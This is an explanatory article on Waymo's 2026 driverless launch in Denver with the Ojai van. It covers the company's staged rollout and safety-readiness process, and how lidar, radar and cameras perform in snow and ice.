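# Waymo's driverless service in Denver and the Ojai robotaxi in winter

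## Waymo, the Ojai and the announcement of July 2026

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, driverless cars that customers hail by app. It began as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Waymo opened its first driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded mainly in the warmer parts of the United States. In 2026 it added Denver, where it snows every winter, and introduced the Ojai, an electric van designed with snow in mind.

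Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Waymo operated in 11 major US cities and gave more than 500,000 driverless rides a week, a number that had doubled in less than a year. Waymo's target for the end of 2026 was a million rides a week. In July, the business news site Quartz listed the cities as Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles according to regulatory filings from May, or 3,500 according to Denver press reports that summer, so half a million rides a week works out at around 18 to 20 a day for each car. According to Waymo, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles with no one driving by the end of June.

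### A ride, and the terms that go with it

Reporter Tamara Chuang describes an August test ride through Denver in The Colorado Sun's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026). Riders can order a car only through the Waymo app, which shows an estimated fare based on the most direct route, so a detour adds nothing to the bill. On Chuang's trip, the car used Bluetooth to locate her host, Waymo product communications manager Chris Bonelli, and drove up to him. The app unlocked the car and two doors slid open. Screens inside showed the route and nearby cars, cyclists, dogs and pedestrians. The car kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at stop signs, and Chuang found the ride smooth and rather slow.

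Passengers may not sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel. If someone grabs the wheel, the car resists, and Waymo's support staff tell the passenger to stop. If that fails, they may pull the car over and end the trip. Riders can reach the same staff with a button on the screen. The staff don't watch every car all the time, but they get an alert when something looks odd. When Chuang's car stood too long with a door open, a voice came on to ask about it. Waymo also keeps crews in each city who can switch a stuck car to manual and drive it away.

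Fares vary with demand and the time of day. According to RideWise, a price comparison tool, the average Waymo ride in 2026 cost $19.69, 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft. Waymo does not take tips, so the gap is smaller for anyone who would have tipped a driver.

Waymo calls its system of sensors, computer and software the Waymo Driver. The vehicle is not part of the system, so Waymo can put the same Driver into different cars. The Ojai uses the sixth generation. Waymo (2026) announced the first fully autonomous operations with that generation in February 2026 and described the system as suitable for several types of vehicle and for places with extreme winter weather.

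Lidar measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light, and the computer uses many such pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the street. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which snow and fog weaken less than they weaken light. Cameras add images of the surroundings. Before its cars can drive themselves in a new city, Waymo maps the streets in detail, including lane markers, stop signs and crosswalks. The software combines this map with live sensor data, predicts what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do next, and plans a path.

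During testing, a Waymo employee called an autonomous specialist sits in the car and can take over the driving. Fully autonomous operation means that no human is behind the wheel. The car may be empty, or it may carry employees or paying customers. This matters for reading the July announcement, because a city can "go fully autonomous" well before its residents can book a ride.

A "fully autonomous" Waymo car can drive itself only under certain conditions. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, and *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations*, by Webb, Smith and colleagues, places the Waymo Driver at Level 4. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the people in the car are "passengers rather than backup drivers", as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* puts it, but only while the car stays within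 the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions of place, road, speed and weather make up its operational design domain. The part most visible to customers is the service area, the mapped zone in which the cars pick people up and drop them off, while weather is less visible. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo judges its readiness against the risks of a particular operational design domain, so a good record on dry streets in Phoenix cannot by itself show whether the cars are ready for a snowstorm in Colorado.

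### The announcement of 8 July 2026

Waymo announced in a short blog post, *From the road* (2026), that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in four more cities: Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Its employees would be the first passengers. The company expected "to welcome the public soon" but gave no date.

Waymo announced nothing else for Denver in the post, and did not mention snow or name the Ojai. The other half of the post was about the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which Waymo had begun testing with the sixth-generation Driver and a specialist on board.

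Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said in *No-mo drivers*, an article in the Denver alternative weekly Westword, that driverless trips would start "in a matter of weeks", for employees only and in a limited set of neighborhoods including RiNo (the River North arts district), Baker and Cherry Creek. She told The Colorado Sun that public service would come "soon" and, when pressed, "later this year". She would not say how many employees Waymo had in Denver. According to the local radio station KOSI 101, a spokesperson also told the Denver Post that the company planned to go fully autonomous "in the coming weeks".

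Waymo gave a timeline of weeks for the employee stage but nothing more specific than the end of the year for the public. It had some reason to be cautious, since it had first told Denver to expect public rides early in 2026 and had just been through a difficult few months. Westword reported two recalls of around 3,800 vehicles each, one in May after a car entered a flooded road and one in June after several drove into freeway construction zones. Over the Fourth of July weekend, days before the announcement, a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out. Waymo said the recalls would not affect Denver.

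When the post appeared, Waymo carried members of the public in 11 cities, but not all of those cities were open to everyone. Dallas opened to everyone on 4 August and San Antonio on 14 October, so Waymo was wrong to write that the four cities would join "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and ride. Waymo usually opens a city by inviting people from a waiting list, which can last for months.

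### The Ojai

Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the Ojai in China only for Waymo. The two companies announced their partnership in 2021. Waymo imports the vans and fits them with its sensors, computers and software at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Bonelli told Patrick George (2026), in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*, that the US restrictions keeping Chinese cars from American buyers would not apply to the Ojai for now.

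The van was called the Zeekr RT until January 2026, and Waymo's *From the road* (2025), the September post announcing the company's arrival in Denver, uses that name. The new name, Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), comes from a town in California. Bonelli told George that Waymo wanted a new name because American consumers do not know the Zeekr brand well, and he told The Colorado Sun that it chose Ojai because the town is known for tranquility, which is how Waymo wants its riders to feel.

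Most of Waymo's earlier fleet consists of Jaguar I-PACEs, electric cars built for private buyers and then converted. The Ojai shares a good deal of hardware with other Zeekr models, but its cabin is laid out for taxi passengers. *Same Driver, new vehicle*, the Waymo post that introduced the van to the public, describes a low step, a flat floor, elevator-style doors, and three large screens for setting the temperature and music. The van also has braille markings, support for screen readers, and a handle in the seat for people who need help getting in or out. It seats four. Zeekr's original concept had no steering wheel. Waymo could still remove the wheel to make room for a fifth passenger, but would first need an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. For winter, the sensor housings have heaters and small wipers to keep off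 ice, salt and dirt.

Cost is the other reason for the new van. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that Waymo wanted to bring the sixth-generation hardware below $20,000 per vehicle, using fewer sensors than before. In late May 2026, only about 100 of Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles were Ojais, according to Quartz (2026), though Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, expected thousands by the end of the year. About 300 were in commercial service by August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). In October Waymo showed a silver version with leatherette seats, carpet and a wireless phone charger, and said that San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas would get it first.

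### In what sense Denver came first

In July Karp told The Colorado Sun that Denver riders would be "among the first to experience the Ojai". Riders in three other cities came first. On 28 May, Waymo said it would offer the van to selected members of the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Those rides were free, and Waymo used them to collect comments. Its employees had already been riding in driverless Ojais for months. On 19 August, the company opened the van to every customer in those three cities, according to Engadget's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson told the Phoenix television station ABC15 that the company was now ready "to begin commercial operations" with the vehicle. Waymo had still not given any public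 rides in Denver, in any vehicle.

There is better support for the narrower claim that Denver was the first city where Waymo's public service opened with the Ojai, though it probably shares that distinction with San Diego and Tampa. The 11 earlier cities had all opened by spring, before the public could ride in an Ojai. San Diego and Tampa opened on the same day as Denver, and in Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), the company's marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, spoke of bringing "our newest vehicle platform" to all three.

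Denver regularly gets heavy snow, unlike San Diego, Tampa and the 11 cities open in July. According to Electrek, Waymo's older hardware had limited it to warmer climates. Waymo chose Denver in 2025 as one of its cold-weather cities, alongside New York and Washington, and Denver was the first of the three to open to the public.

Waymo's driving record up to July 2026 is limited evidence of how its cars perform in winter. The company's safety analysis to the end of June 2026 covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo had trained the sixth-generation system in the snow of the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and upstate New York, and had tested cars in Denver with specialists in the driver's seat. At the time of the July announcement, however, it had not yet carried members of the public through a Denver winter.

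Public rides in Denver began on 1 September 2026.

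## The stages from mapping to public rides

Waymo took a year to go from its first cars in Denver to its first public riders there. It follows roughly the same stages in each city. People first drive the cars to map the streets, and then the cars drive themselves with an autonomous specialist in the driver's seat. Next, the specialist gets out and only Waymo employees ride. Waymo then opens rides to invited members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app. In Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), Bonelli listed the same first steps for that city and said the human would leave the car "once we've validated our technology" on its streets.

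Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a post about Miami and four other southern cities, outlines that validation. Engineers compare the cars' driving in the new city with a trusted baseline and look for local peculiarities. They adjust the software where needed, then retest it on the road and in simulation. Waymo wrote that it finds fewer peculiarities with each new city, though by then it had opened mainly in warmer places.

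### Mapping by hand

About a dozen Jaguars and Zeekr RTs arrived in Denver in the first days of September 2025 with people driving them. Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025) called this an "exploratory phase" of mapping streets and talking to local officials. The cars gather data for the detailed map that the software will later rely on, and on how people in Denver drive. This phase does not test the Waymo Driver's own driving.

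The mapping lasted at least three months. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) reported that in December, autonomous driving with a person on board was still "the next step" and had no date. Waymo was also consulting local groups on its plans, including the Colorado Center for the Blind and the motorists' club AAA Colorado.

### Driving with a specialist on board

The second stage must have begun by the end of January 2026, because that month a specialist in Denver switched off autonomous driving shortly before hitting a parked truck. The stage lasted until July. Westword reported that specialists were still in the driver's seat then, mapping streets and testing how the cars handled winter weather.

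A specialist makes testing safer but also hides some of the software's mistakes. If the specialist brakes and there is no crash, Waymo still needs to know whether the car would have crashed without help. Webb and colleagues describe how Waymo's engineers take the recording of the drive up to the moment the specialist took over, then let the software carry on in a simulation that also models what other people on the road would have done. If the simulated car hits something, the engineers estimate how bad the crash would have been. They add up many such cases to predict a crash rate for the city, which they compare with a rate for human drivers.

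Engineers can also rerun old recordings with new software. This is much faster than testing with a specialist on board, but it relies more on simulation. With a specialist on board, the software actually drives most of the way. Waymo uses both methods and tracks whether the car avoids crashes, finishes its trips and obeys traffic rules.

Both methods involve guesswork. Webb and colleagues acknowledge "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how people would have reacted to the car and about which human crash rate makes a fair comparison. Crash statistics are plentiful in the United States but hard to break down to match the particular roads and conditions a robotaxi will face.

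### Deciding that the car can go alone

Under the framework that Webb and colleagues set out in 2020, Waymo must make a new, formal "readiness determination" for the specific vehicle and use before it removes the specialist and moves from supervised testing to driverless operation. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company repeats this kind of analysis before it enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, both of which it was doing in Denver.

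The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the industry and regulators define safety. It does not mean zero risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) divides this standard into twelve criteria, several of which concern crashes. Engineers test the software in situations where another road user does something dangerous, and compare the result with a benchmark such as a model of a sober, attentive human driver. They also predict the cars' crash rate per million miles at each level of severity. They look separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and at the kinds of situation most likely to cause serious injury.

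Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, hazards in the system's design and known software bugs, which engineers rate by the worst harm each could plausibly do. Engineers must also check the system against its written requirements, and managers must review any remaining risk above "very low". Another criterion, for cars that get in the way, sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and "strandings", meaning stops after which someone has to retrieve the car. The twelfth criterion is continuous monitoring on the road, in which staff watch for new dangers and can suspend all or part of the service.

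Each method has an owner inside Waymo who writes a report on the version under review. A committee of senior leaders bases a recommendation on these reports, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The board also approves the targets beforehand, which makes it harder to lower them for a version that falls short. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked a launch.

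The board can also approve a launch with limits. It can release new software to part of the fleet first, cap the total miles the cars may drive, or allot fewer of those miles to some cities. It can also exclude conditions in which it has less confidence; the paper's example is denser fog. So the board could approve driverless cars for Denver but exclude some of the city's weather conditions.

The paper is detailed by industry standards, but outsiders cannot use it to check Waymo's decision. All nine authors work for Waymo, as do the people who make the decision. The paper gives no numerical targets, so nobody outside the company can tell what score the cars needed in Denver or by how much they exceeded it. Favarò and colleagues say companies and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

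### Empty cars, employees and the first customers

Driverless trips began in Denver within a week or two of the July announcement. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that by the third week of August, dozens of Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026) described these empty trips as the final stage of testing.

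With no specialist on board, Waymo has to handle problems remotely or send someone out. Favarò and colleagues mention separate reviews of whether the company is ready to run the service and handle incidents. In August, Waymo was still preparing the Denver depots where it cleans, charges and services the cars, and the fire department had yet to hold a training session with the company on keeping robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. Bonelli told The Colorado Sun that Waymo had to meet "stringent internal safety and rider quality statistics" before it let the public ride, but he gave no figures.

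Waymo carried its first public riders on 1 September. It chose them from tens of thousands of people who had signed up, and its fleet had "dozens" of cars, Prentzel (2026) reported in The Colorado Sun. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* noted that the company would not say how many riders it was admitting at first. Waymo Premier, a subscription priced at $29.99 a month, includes early access in new cities.

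Inviting people gradually keeps demand in line with the number of cars. It also fits the cautious rollout that Favarò and colleagues describe, because fewer trips mean fewer chances for something to go wrong while staff check whether the cars perform as predicted.

### Open to everyone?

On 14 October Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app. It did not mention Denver in that post, and it had still not announced an open service there by the end of October. The waiting-list stage has varied a good deal from city to city, going by Waymo's announcements for Nashville, Dallas and Houston:

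| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | about 6 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | Not by the end of October 2026 | More than 8 weeks |

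Denver's wait is therefore not unusual, though it is longer than the wait in the two cities that launched with it. Approaching winter could explain the difference, but Waymo gave no reason.

### How the date moved

Waymo's first Denver announcement, on 2 September 2025, promised a driverless service only "in the future". CBS News' *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver* (2025) reports that Karp said that week she was not sure how long it would take. Two weeks later, The Colorado Sun (2025) wrote that the company had committed only to a vague "2026".

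Westword's *Buckle Up* (2025), published that autumn, gave the more ambitious date for rides, "by early next year", although Karp said in the same article only that the cars would begin operating downtown in 2026. In July 2026 Westword wrote that Waymo itself had originally said "early in 2026" and was now late. If so, Waymo missed that date by about five months, though it still met the looser target of 2026.

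By July the launch target was "later this year". On 18 August, two weeks before the launch, Bonelli said "very soon" but still would not name a day.

Waymo did not publicly explain the delay. Westword mentioned the May and June recalls alongside the delay but did not say they caused it. In July, Karp told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the company had spent the previous months familiarizing the Waymo Driver with the city, setting up local teams and meeting community groups, as it does everywhere.

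Waymo's Denver service fell behind its Dallas service while specialists were still in the cars. According to The Colorado Sun, Dallas took 13 months from Waymo's announcement to a service open to everyone. Denver passed 13 months in early October and still had a waiting list. In Dallas, Waymo was about to start driverless operation in November 2025, about four months after the announcement, and it invited the first public riders in February. Denver took ten months to reach driverless operation, but it then moved quickly, launching public rides after less than two months of employee rides.

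Those ten months included a whole winter, which Waymo used for testing. The dates are consistent with Waymo wanting to see its cars in Denver snow before removing the specialists, but the need to prepare a new van for service may also have affected the schedule.

### How the cars behaved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In August, The Colorado Sun found one Waymo report from Denver in the previous year's data, about the January collision with a parked truck. A Waymo car was in a construction zone when the person behind the wheel turned off autonomous driving to move closer to the curb. The driver "briefly accelerated forward, and then began braking", according to the report, and hit the empty pickup. The car had been going 6 mph just before the collision. The crash is weak evidence about the software because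 a human was driving.

In July the same newspaper counted three automated-vehicle crashes in Colorado but did not say which companies' cars were involved. As of August, a city spokesman could find no tickets that Denver police had issued to Waymo for moving violations.

Construction on Colfax Avenue, one of Denver's main streets, caused more trouble. Westword reported that a Waymo got stuck among cones and lane closures in the middle of the avenue in August, and Axios reported that more than one car had difficulty there. Westword had already warned the previous autumn that closed lanes and ramps had repeatedly confused Waymo's cars in San Francisco, and the June recall was about construction zones on freeways. Nobody reported an injury on Colfax, but a car that stops in the road can hold up the traffic behind it, including ambulances, so Waymo counts such stops when it decides whether a city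 is ready.

Axios also mentioned a chain-reaction crash shortly before the launch, in which another vehicle was pushed into a stopped Waymo. By that account, the Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but Axios gave no date, place or information about injuries.

Waymo arranged rides for several reporters in August, and at least three of the rides followed the same route of about 20 minutes, from Alamo Placita Park to Washington Park and back. The reporters mostly found the cars cautious and competent. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes how another car left the robotaxi stranded in an intersection as the light turned red. The robotaxi checked behind it and backed up to the line. The robotaxi carrying Westword's reporter crossed a dashed line to give room to a man getting into his parked car. It also slowed well below the speed limit whenever people stood near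 the road, and the frequent braking made the ride a bit jerky.

That caution sometimes confused people. The Axios reporter's car stopped for a woman who seemed about to cross outside a crosswalk. She waved it on twice, but it didn't move. Oncoming traffic stopped too, and she eventually threw up her hands and crossed.

On another ride, with Maggie Bryan of the local television station Denver7, tree trimmers were blocking a side street. Bonelli said the suggestion was to make a three-point turn and go back, which the car did. A robotaxi in that position can request help from Waymo's remote staff, who answer its questions but, according to Webb and colleagues, cannot steer it from a distance.

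The Axios reporter enjoyed the trip but said one short, company-arranged demonstration was not enough to judge how Waymo performs day after day. The rides also took place in summer, on a route the company knew well.

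## How the Ojai's sensors work in snow

Falling snow gets between a robotaxi's sensors and the street, and snow, slush or ice sticks to the covers that protect them. Software can remove many of the flakes from the data, but it can do little about an iced-over cover because the sensor behind it collects hardly any data. The Ojai therefore has heaters and wipers as well as three types of sensor.

### Snowflakes and lidar

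How well a lidar works depends on how much of each laser pulse comes back to it. Northrop, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Can Automated Vehicles “See” in Minnesota?*, give the standard equation for P, the power that returns from a distance R:

P(R) = K × G(R) × β(R) × T(R)

K describes the instrument and G the geometry of the measurement. The weather affects the other two terms. β, the backscatter coefficient, is a measure of how strongly the air at that distance reflects light back toward the sensor. T is the share of the light that survives the trip out and back:

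T(R) = exp(−2 ∫₀ᴿ α(r) dr)

Here α is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air scatters or absorbs light. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the same air twice. If snowfall raises α to 0.01 per meter all along the street, about 37% of the light survives the round trip to an object 50 meters away, but only 14% survives the round trip to one 100 meters away. Snow also raises β, so flakes near the car reflect some light back too.

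These effects cause false points, missing points and points of the wrong brightness in the lidar's three-dimensional picture, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railroad crossings.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) estimated that false points from falling snow made up an average of 9% of the points in 2,050 lidar scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, with individual scans ranging from 0.7% to 28%. In Canadian recordings with lighter snow, the average was 6.7%. They then ran five object-detection programs, trained on clear-weather data, on the Michigan scans. Deleting the snow points first improved the programs' accuracy in finding cars by an average of 6.7%. Deleting them made almost no difference on the Canadian recordings, for which Yang and Bos had retrained the programs.

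Software can pick out snowflakes in lidar data in several ways. Northrop and colleagues at the University of Minnesota built a filter that deletes a point if its reflection is weak and it lies close to the lidar and above the ground. Other filters delete points that have no near neighbors. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, this works for drifting snowflakes but often fails in dense fog or rain, where each false point has many others nearby. These filters might also fail in heavy snow. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a lidar recording in which falling snow resembled a dense cloud of fog around the car.

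Yang and Bos also found, unexpectedly, that the programs detected cars better in heavier snow, probably because the number of lidar points on each car rose with the snowfall. Clean car paint acts a bit like a mirror, so a pulse that strikes it at a shallow angle bounces away from the sensor. A coat of snow scatters the light in all directions, including back to the lidar, and makes the car slightly bigger. *All Weather Perception* (2016), an earlier study of sensors on self-driving vehicles, also reported better lidar returns from snow-covered objects.

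This does not mean that a robotaxi drives better in a blizzard. Yang and Bos tested only cars and don't yet know whether the effect holds for pedestrians, who are smaller and don't usually stand outside long enough to get covered in snow. It may not hold for every lidar either, since Northrop and colleagues found that snow on the ground reflected their laser weakly. Yang and Bos also cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50%. That study combined recordings from several different lidars, so differences between them may account for part of the drop.

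Ice on an object affects lidar differently from snow. TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* (2026) describes a British test in which engineers built up eight layers of ice on several objects by spraying them with water in a chamber cooled to −15°C. The reflection from a road sign weakened with each layer up to the sixth, but the lidar still recorded about as many points on the sign as before. It recorded fewer points on a glass panel and some plants.

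Traffic can worsen snow's effect on lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* reports on tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow whirled up by two cars left gaps in the lidar's view ahead and behind. Such gaps require a lot of loose snow on the road and are uncommon in city traffic. Exhaust can also cause false detections. In one case in *All Weather Perception*, the lidar detected an exhaust plume that was invisible to the eye, and the software classified it as a person and a car.

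A self-driving car can also use lidar to work out its own position. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) compared the amount of snow in the Canadian recordings with the accuracy of one lidar positioning program. It found that the program worked in significant snowfall, but warns that gusts of snow in a harsh storm could make positioning fail.

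### Cameras and radar

Cameras need contrast between an object and its background, and snow reduces that contrast. In *All Weather Perception*, the camera eventually could not distinguish the edges of objects in heavy snow. Water on the lens caused even more trouble. The detection software no longer recognized pedestrians and cars, although the lidar could work through a wet cover. Those tests are ten years old, and detection software has improved a lot since, but cameras still have the same basic weakness. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of sensor problems, lists glare, condensation, drops on the lens and loss of contrast in fog among the things that degrade a camera's image.

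Radar is the sensor least affected by snow in the air. Car radars typically operate at 77 to 79 gigahertz, which gives a wavelength of about 4 millimeters. The lidar in the Minnesota tests used light with a wavelength about 2,500 times shorter. Waves largely pass around particles much smaller than their wavelength, so fog and fine snow that scatter laser light have little effect on radar. The longer wavelength also means that radar shows a vehicle's shape in less detail than lidar does.

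Radar can still fail if enough snow builds up on its cover. *All Weather Perception* reports that radar tolerated water, but that packed snow and ice from highway driving could disable it. Possenti and colleagues found that water and dust on the cover can weaken the signal. They also found much less research on radar faults than on camera and lidar faults, so radar's good reputation in winter is based on fewer studies.

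### Ice on the cover and the 99% figure

After Waymo announced a round of winter test trips in August 2024, Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* (2024) warned that ice on a lidar's lens can cut its data by 99%. The figure comes from Northrop and colleagues, who tested a single lidar made by the American company Luminar, not a Waymo car. They mounted it on the roof of a vehicle and drove it through moderate snow in February 2021 and a snowstorm that March.

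Snow that landed on the lidar's lens quickly turned to ice. In the worst conditions, the lidar detected no vehicles on the highway. To get usable data, the researchers had to clean the lens by hand every three minutes, which they could not do on the highway. A robotaxi with the same problem would have to stop about six times on a 20-minute ride like the ones Waymo gave reporters in August.

On the day of the snowstorm, Northrop and colleagues also set up the lidar indoors and pointed it at a vehicle outside. The lens stayed free of ice, and the lidar measured the vehicle through the falling snow, with some false points from nearby flakes. They concluded that ice on the lens was the main cause of bad data.

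The 99% figure is less well supported than the rest of the study. Northrop and colleagues give it in their summary as something that "may" happen under a thick layer of ice, but their chapter on the snow tests does not show how they arrived at it. It is best read as a rough claim that an iced-over lidar is nearly useless. The researchers recommend heating the lens or mounting the lidar inside the car, and also mention automatic wipers. Luminar told them that it had not yet solved the problem. Jalopnik acknowledged that Waymo also had cameras and radar and would probably add heaters.

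### The sixth-generation sensors

Waymo presented the sixth-generation hardware in August 2024. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* compares it with the fifth-generation system on the Jaguar and puts the overall reduction in sensors at 42%, which implies that the number of radars did not change:

| Sensor | Fifth generation (Jaguar) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
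|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Waymo could remove so many cameras because the new ones are better. Their 17-megapixel imager has just over twice as many pixels as an 8-megapixel one, so each camera can cover about twice as much of the surroundings in the same detail. According to Waymo, the imager also works better in low light and can pick out details in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at it. Waymo also moved more of the processing onto its own chips, which reduced the number of separate parts.

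Waymo also redesigned how the lidar lights up a scene and processes the reflections, partly to get through bad weather and the spray from vehicles on freeways. The radar has new software for rain and snow. Waymo says it built extra range into the sensors so that they can still detect objects far enough away when bad weather reduces that range. The company has not said how much range they lose in snow.

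The Ojai also has microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers, around the dome on its roof. They pick up sirens and railroad crossings, and Waymo says they can often detect which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle is visible. That could help when snow hides an ambulance's lights, but Waymo does not mention snow when describing the microphones.

With 23 sensors, the Ojai still has more than one view of most things around it. Waymo says the sensors' fields of view overlap on all sides of the vehicle, up to 500 meters away. If slush covers a camera on the left side as a cyclist approaches, a short-range lidar can still measure the cyclist's distance to within centimeters, and a radar can measure the cyclist's speed. Another camera may also capture part of the same area.

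Lidar and radar cannot tell a red light from a green one, so the car still needs at least one clear camera facing the traffic light.

The software must also detect when a sensor has a problem. Possenti and colleagues point out that combining data from several sensors can hide a fault, because the car keeps detecting objects and the combined result doesn't show which sensor has failed or why. They argue that cars need separate diagnostic software for this. Waymo says its software continually adjusts each sensor for the best performance, but it has not explained in its hardware posts how the car recognizes ice on a sensor cover.

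### Compared with camera-only cars

Some companies, most prominently Tesla, rely on cameras alone. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins (2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*) that he expects cars with several types of sensor to handle snow more easily. He said cameras will have "a lot of trouble with blowing snow", while radar will be a real help. He thought a system like Waymo's should be able to cope eventually.

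Curtis Walker, who studies weather and transportation at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, said in The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025) that lidar and radar can still measure the distance to the vehicle ahead when rain or snow blocks the cameras. Frances Zhu, a Colorado School of Mines professor who studies how autonomous systems perceive their surroundings, uses the self-driving feature in her Tesla. She told Westword that she considers Waymo safer than Tesla and noted that Waymo's cars have more sensors.

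The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) provides some evidence for this view. It summarizes closed-track tests of five vehicles, in which rain and ice still affected the systems that combined radar with cameras, but less consistently than they affected the camera-only system. The tests covered technology that helps a human driver steer and brake, so the result supports combining sensors in general but doesn't show how well a robotaxi would perform.

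Tristan Swedish, co-founder of the imaging company Ubicept, disagrees with adding more hardware. "The more sensors you have the more likely you have to fail," he said in Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?*, and he noted that extra sensors also cost more. He would rather improve the software, for instance so that it can distinguish the glare of headlights on fog or a snowbank from the road. Ubicept develops such software, so Swedish has a commercial interest in the argument.

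Koopman and Swedish could both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of failure. If each sensor had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 33% with 40 sensors and 21% with 23. More sensors therefore mean more repairs, and Waymo's cuts should reduce them. But if three sensors covered the same area, the chance of all three failing on the same day would be one in a million.

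In a snowstorm, that last figure is far too optimistic. The slush that covers a camera can also cover the lidar and radar next to it, so one failure makes others more likely. Possenti and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has systematically cataloged how different faults interact. In winter, the benefit of having three types of sensor depends a good deal on keeping them clean.

### Heaters, wipers and coatings

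Waymo said in 2024 that it protects every sensor because its vehicles spend long periods outdoors without anyone attending to them. If ice builds up on a robotaxi, there is no driver to scrape it off, and passengers can't reach the roof.

Heaters are the sensors' basic protection in freezing weather. They melt ice and can prevent the problem the lidar had in Minnesota, where snowflakes froze onto its cover. Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, told Hawkins that the company was fitting more powerful heaters to defrost all the sensors.

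Melting leaves water, which can blur a camera's image or refreeze. Hawkins reports that small mechanical wipers clear snow off the roof lidar. Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Coming To Denver And Seattle* reports that several other sensors also have wipers. Electrek also mentions water-repellent coatings. Northrop and colleagues expected such materials to reduce icing but noted that nobody had tested this on the lidar design they were considering.

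In its main posts on the sixth-generation hardware, Waymo refers only to "integrated cleaning systems" and, in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), to an automated system with heating elements. Waymo may also clean salt and grime off its sensors with washer fluid, as many cars do with their windshields, but these posts do not mention fluid or sprayers. Waymo can adapt the cleaning equipment for vehicles in colder places, although it did not say what it would change.

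In the 2025 post, Waymo wrote that the system keeps the sensors clear so that the car can go on carrying riders "without needing to pull over". Waymo tested the hardware in a snow chamber but did not publish any results with the post, so it is hard to tell whether the claim holds only for a light dusting or also for hours of wet, sticky snow near freezing.

### What the Jaguar could do

The sixth-generation Ojai had 17 fewer sensors than the fifth-generation Jaguar. Chen told Hawkins that the fifth generation could handle cold weather and light snow, but that Waymo was designing and testing the sixth for severe winter conditions.

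In July 2025, Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated the Waymo Driver for driverless operation in snow or with snow on the ground, The Denver Gazette reported. Chen made his comment about the Jaguar handling light snow three months later, so he was probably describing what it could do with a specialist on board.

Other kinds of bad weather caused fewer problems. In 2024 Waymo wrote that the fifth generation provided reliable service in extreme heat, fog, rain and hail. In 2023, however, several of its cars in San Francisco pulled over because of fog and blocked traffic.

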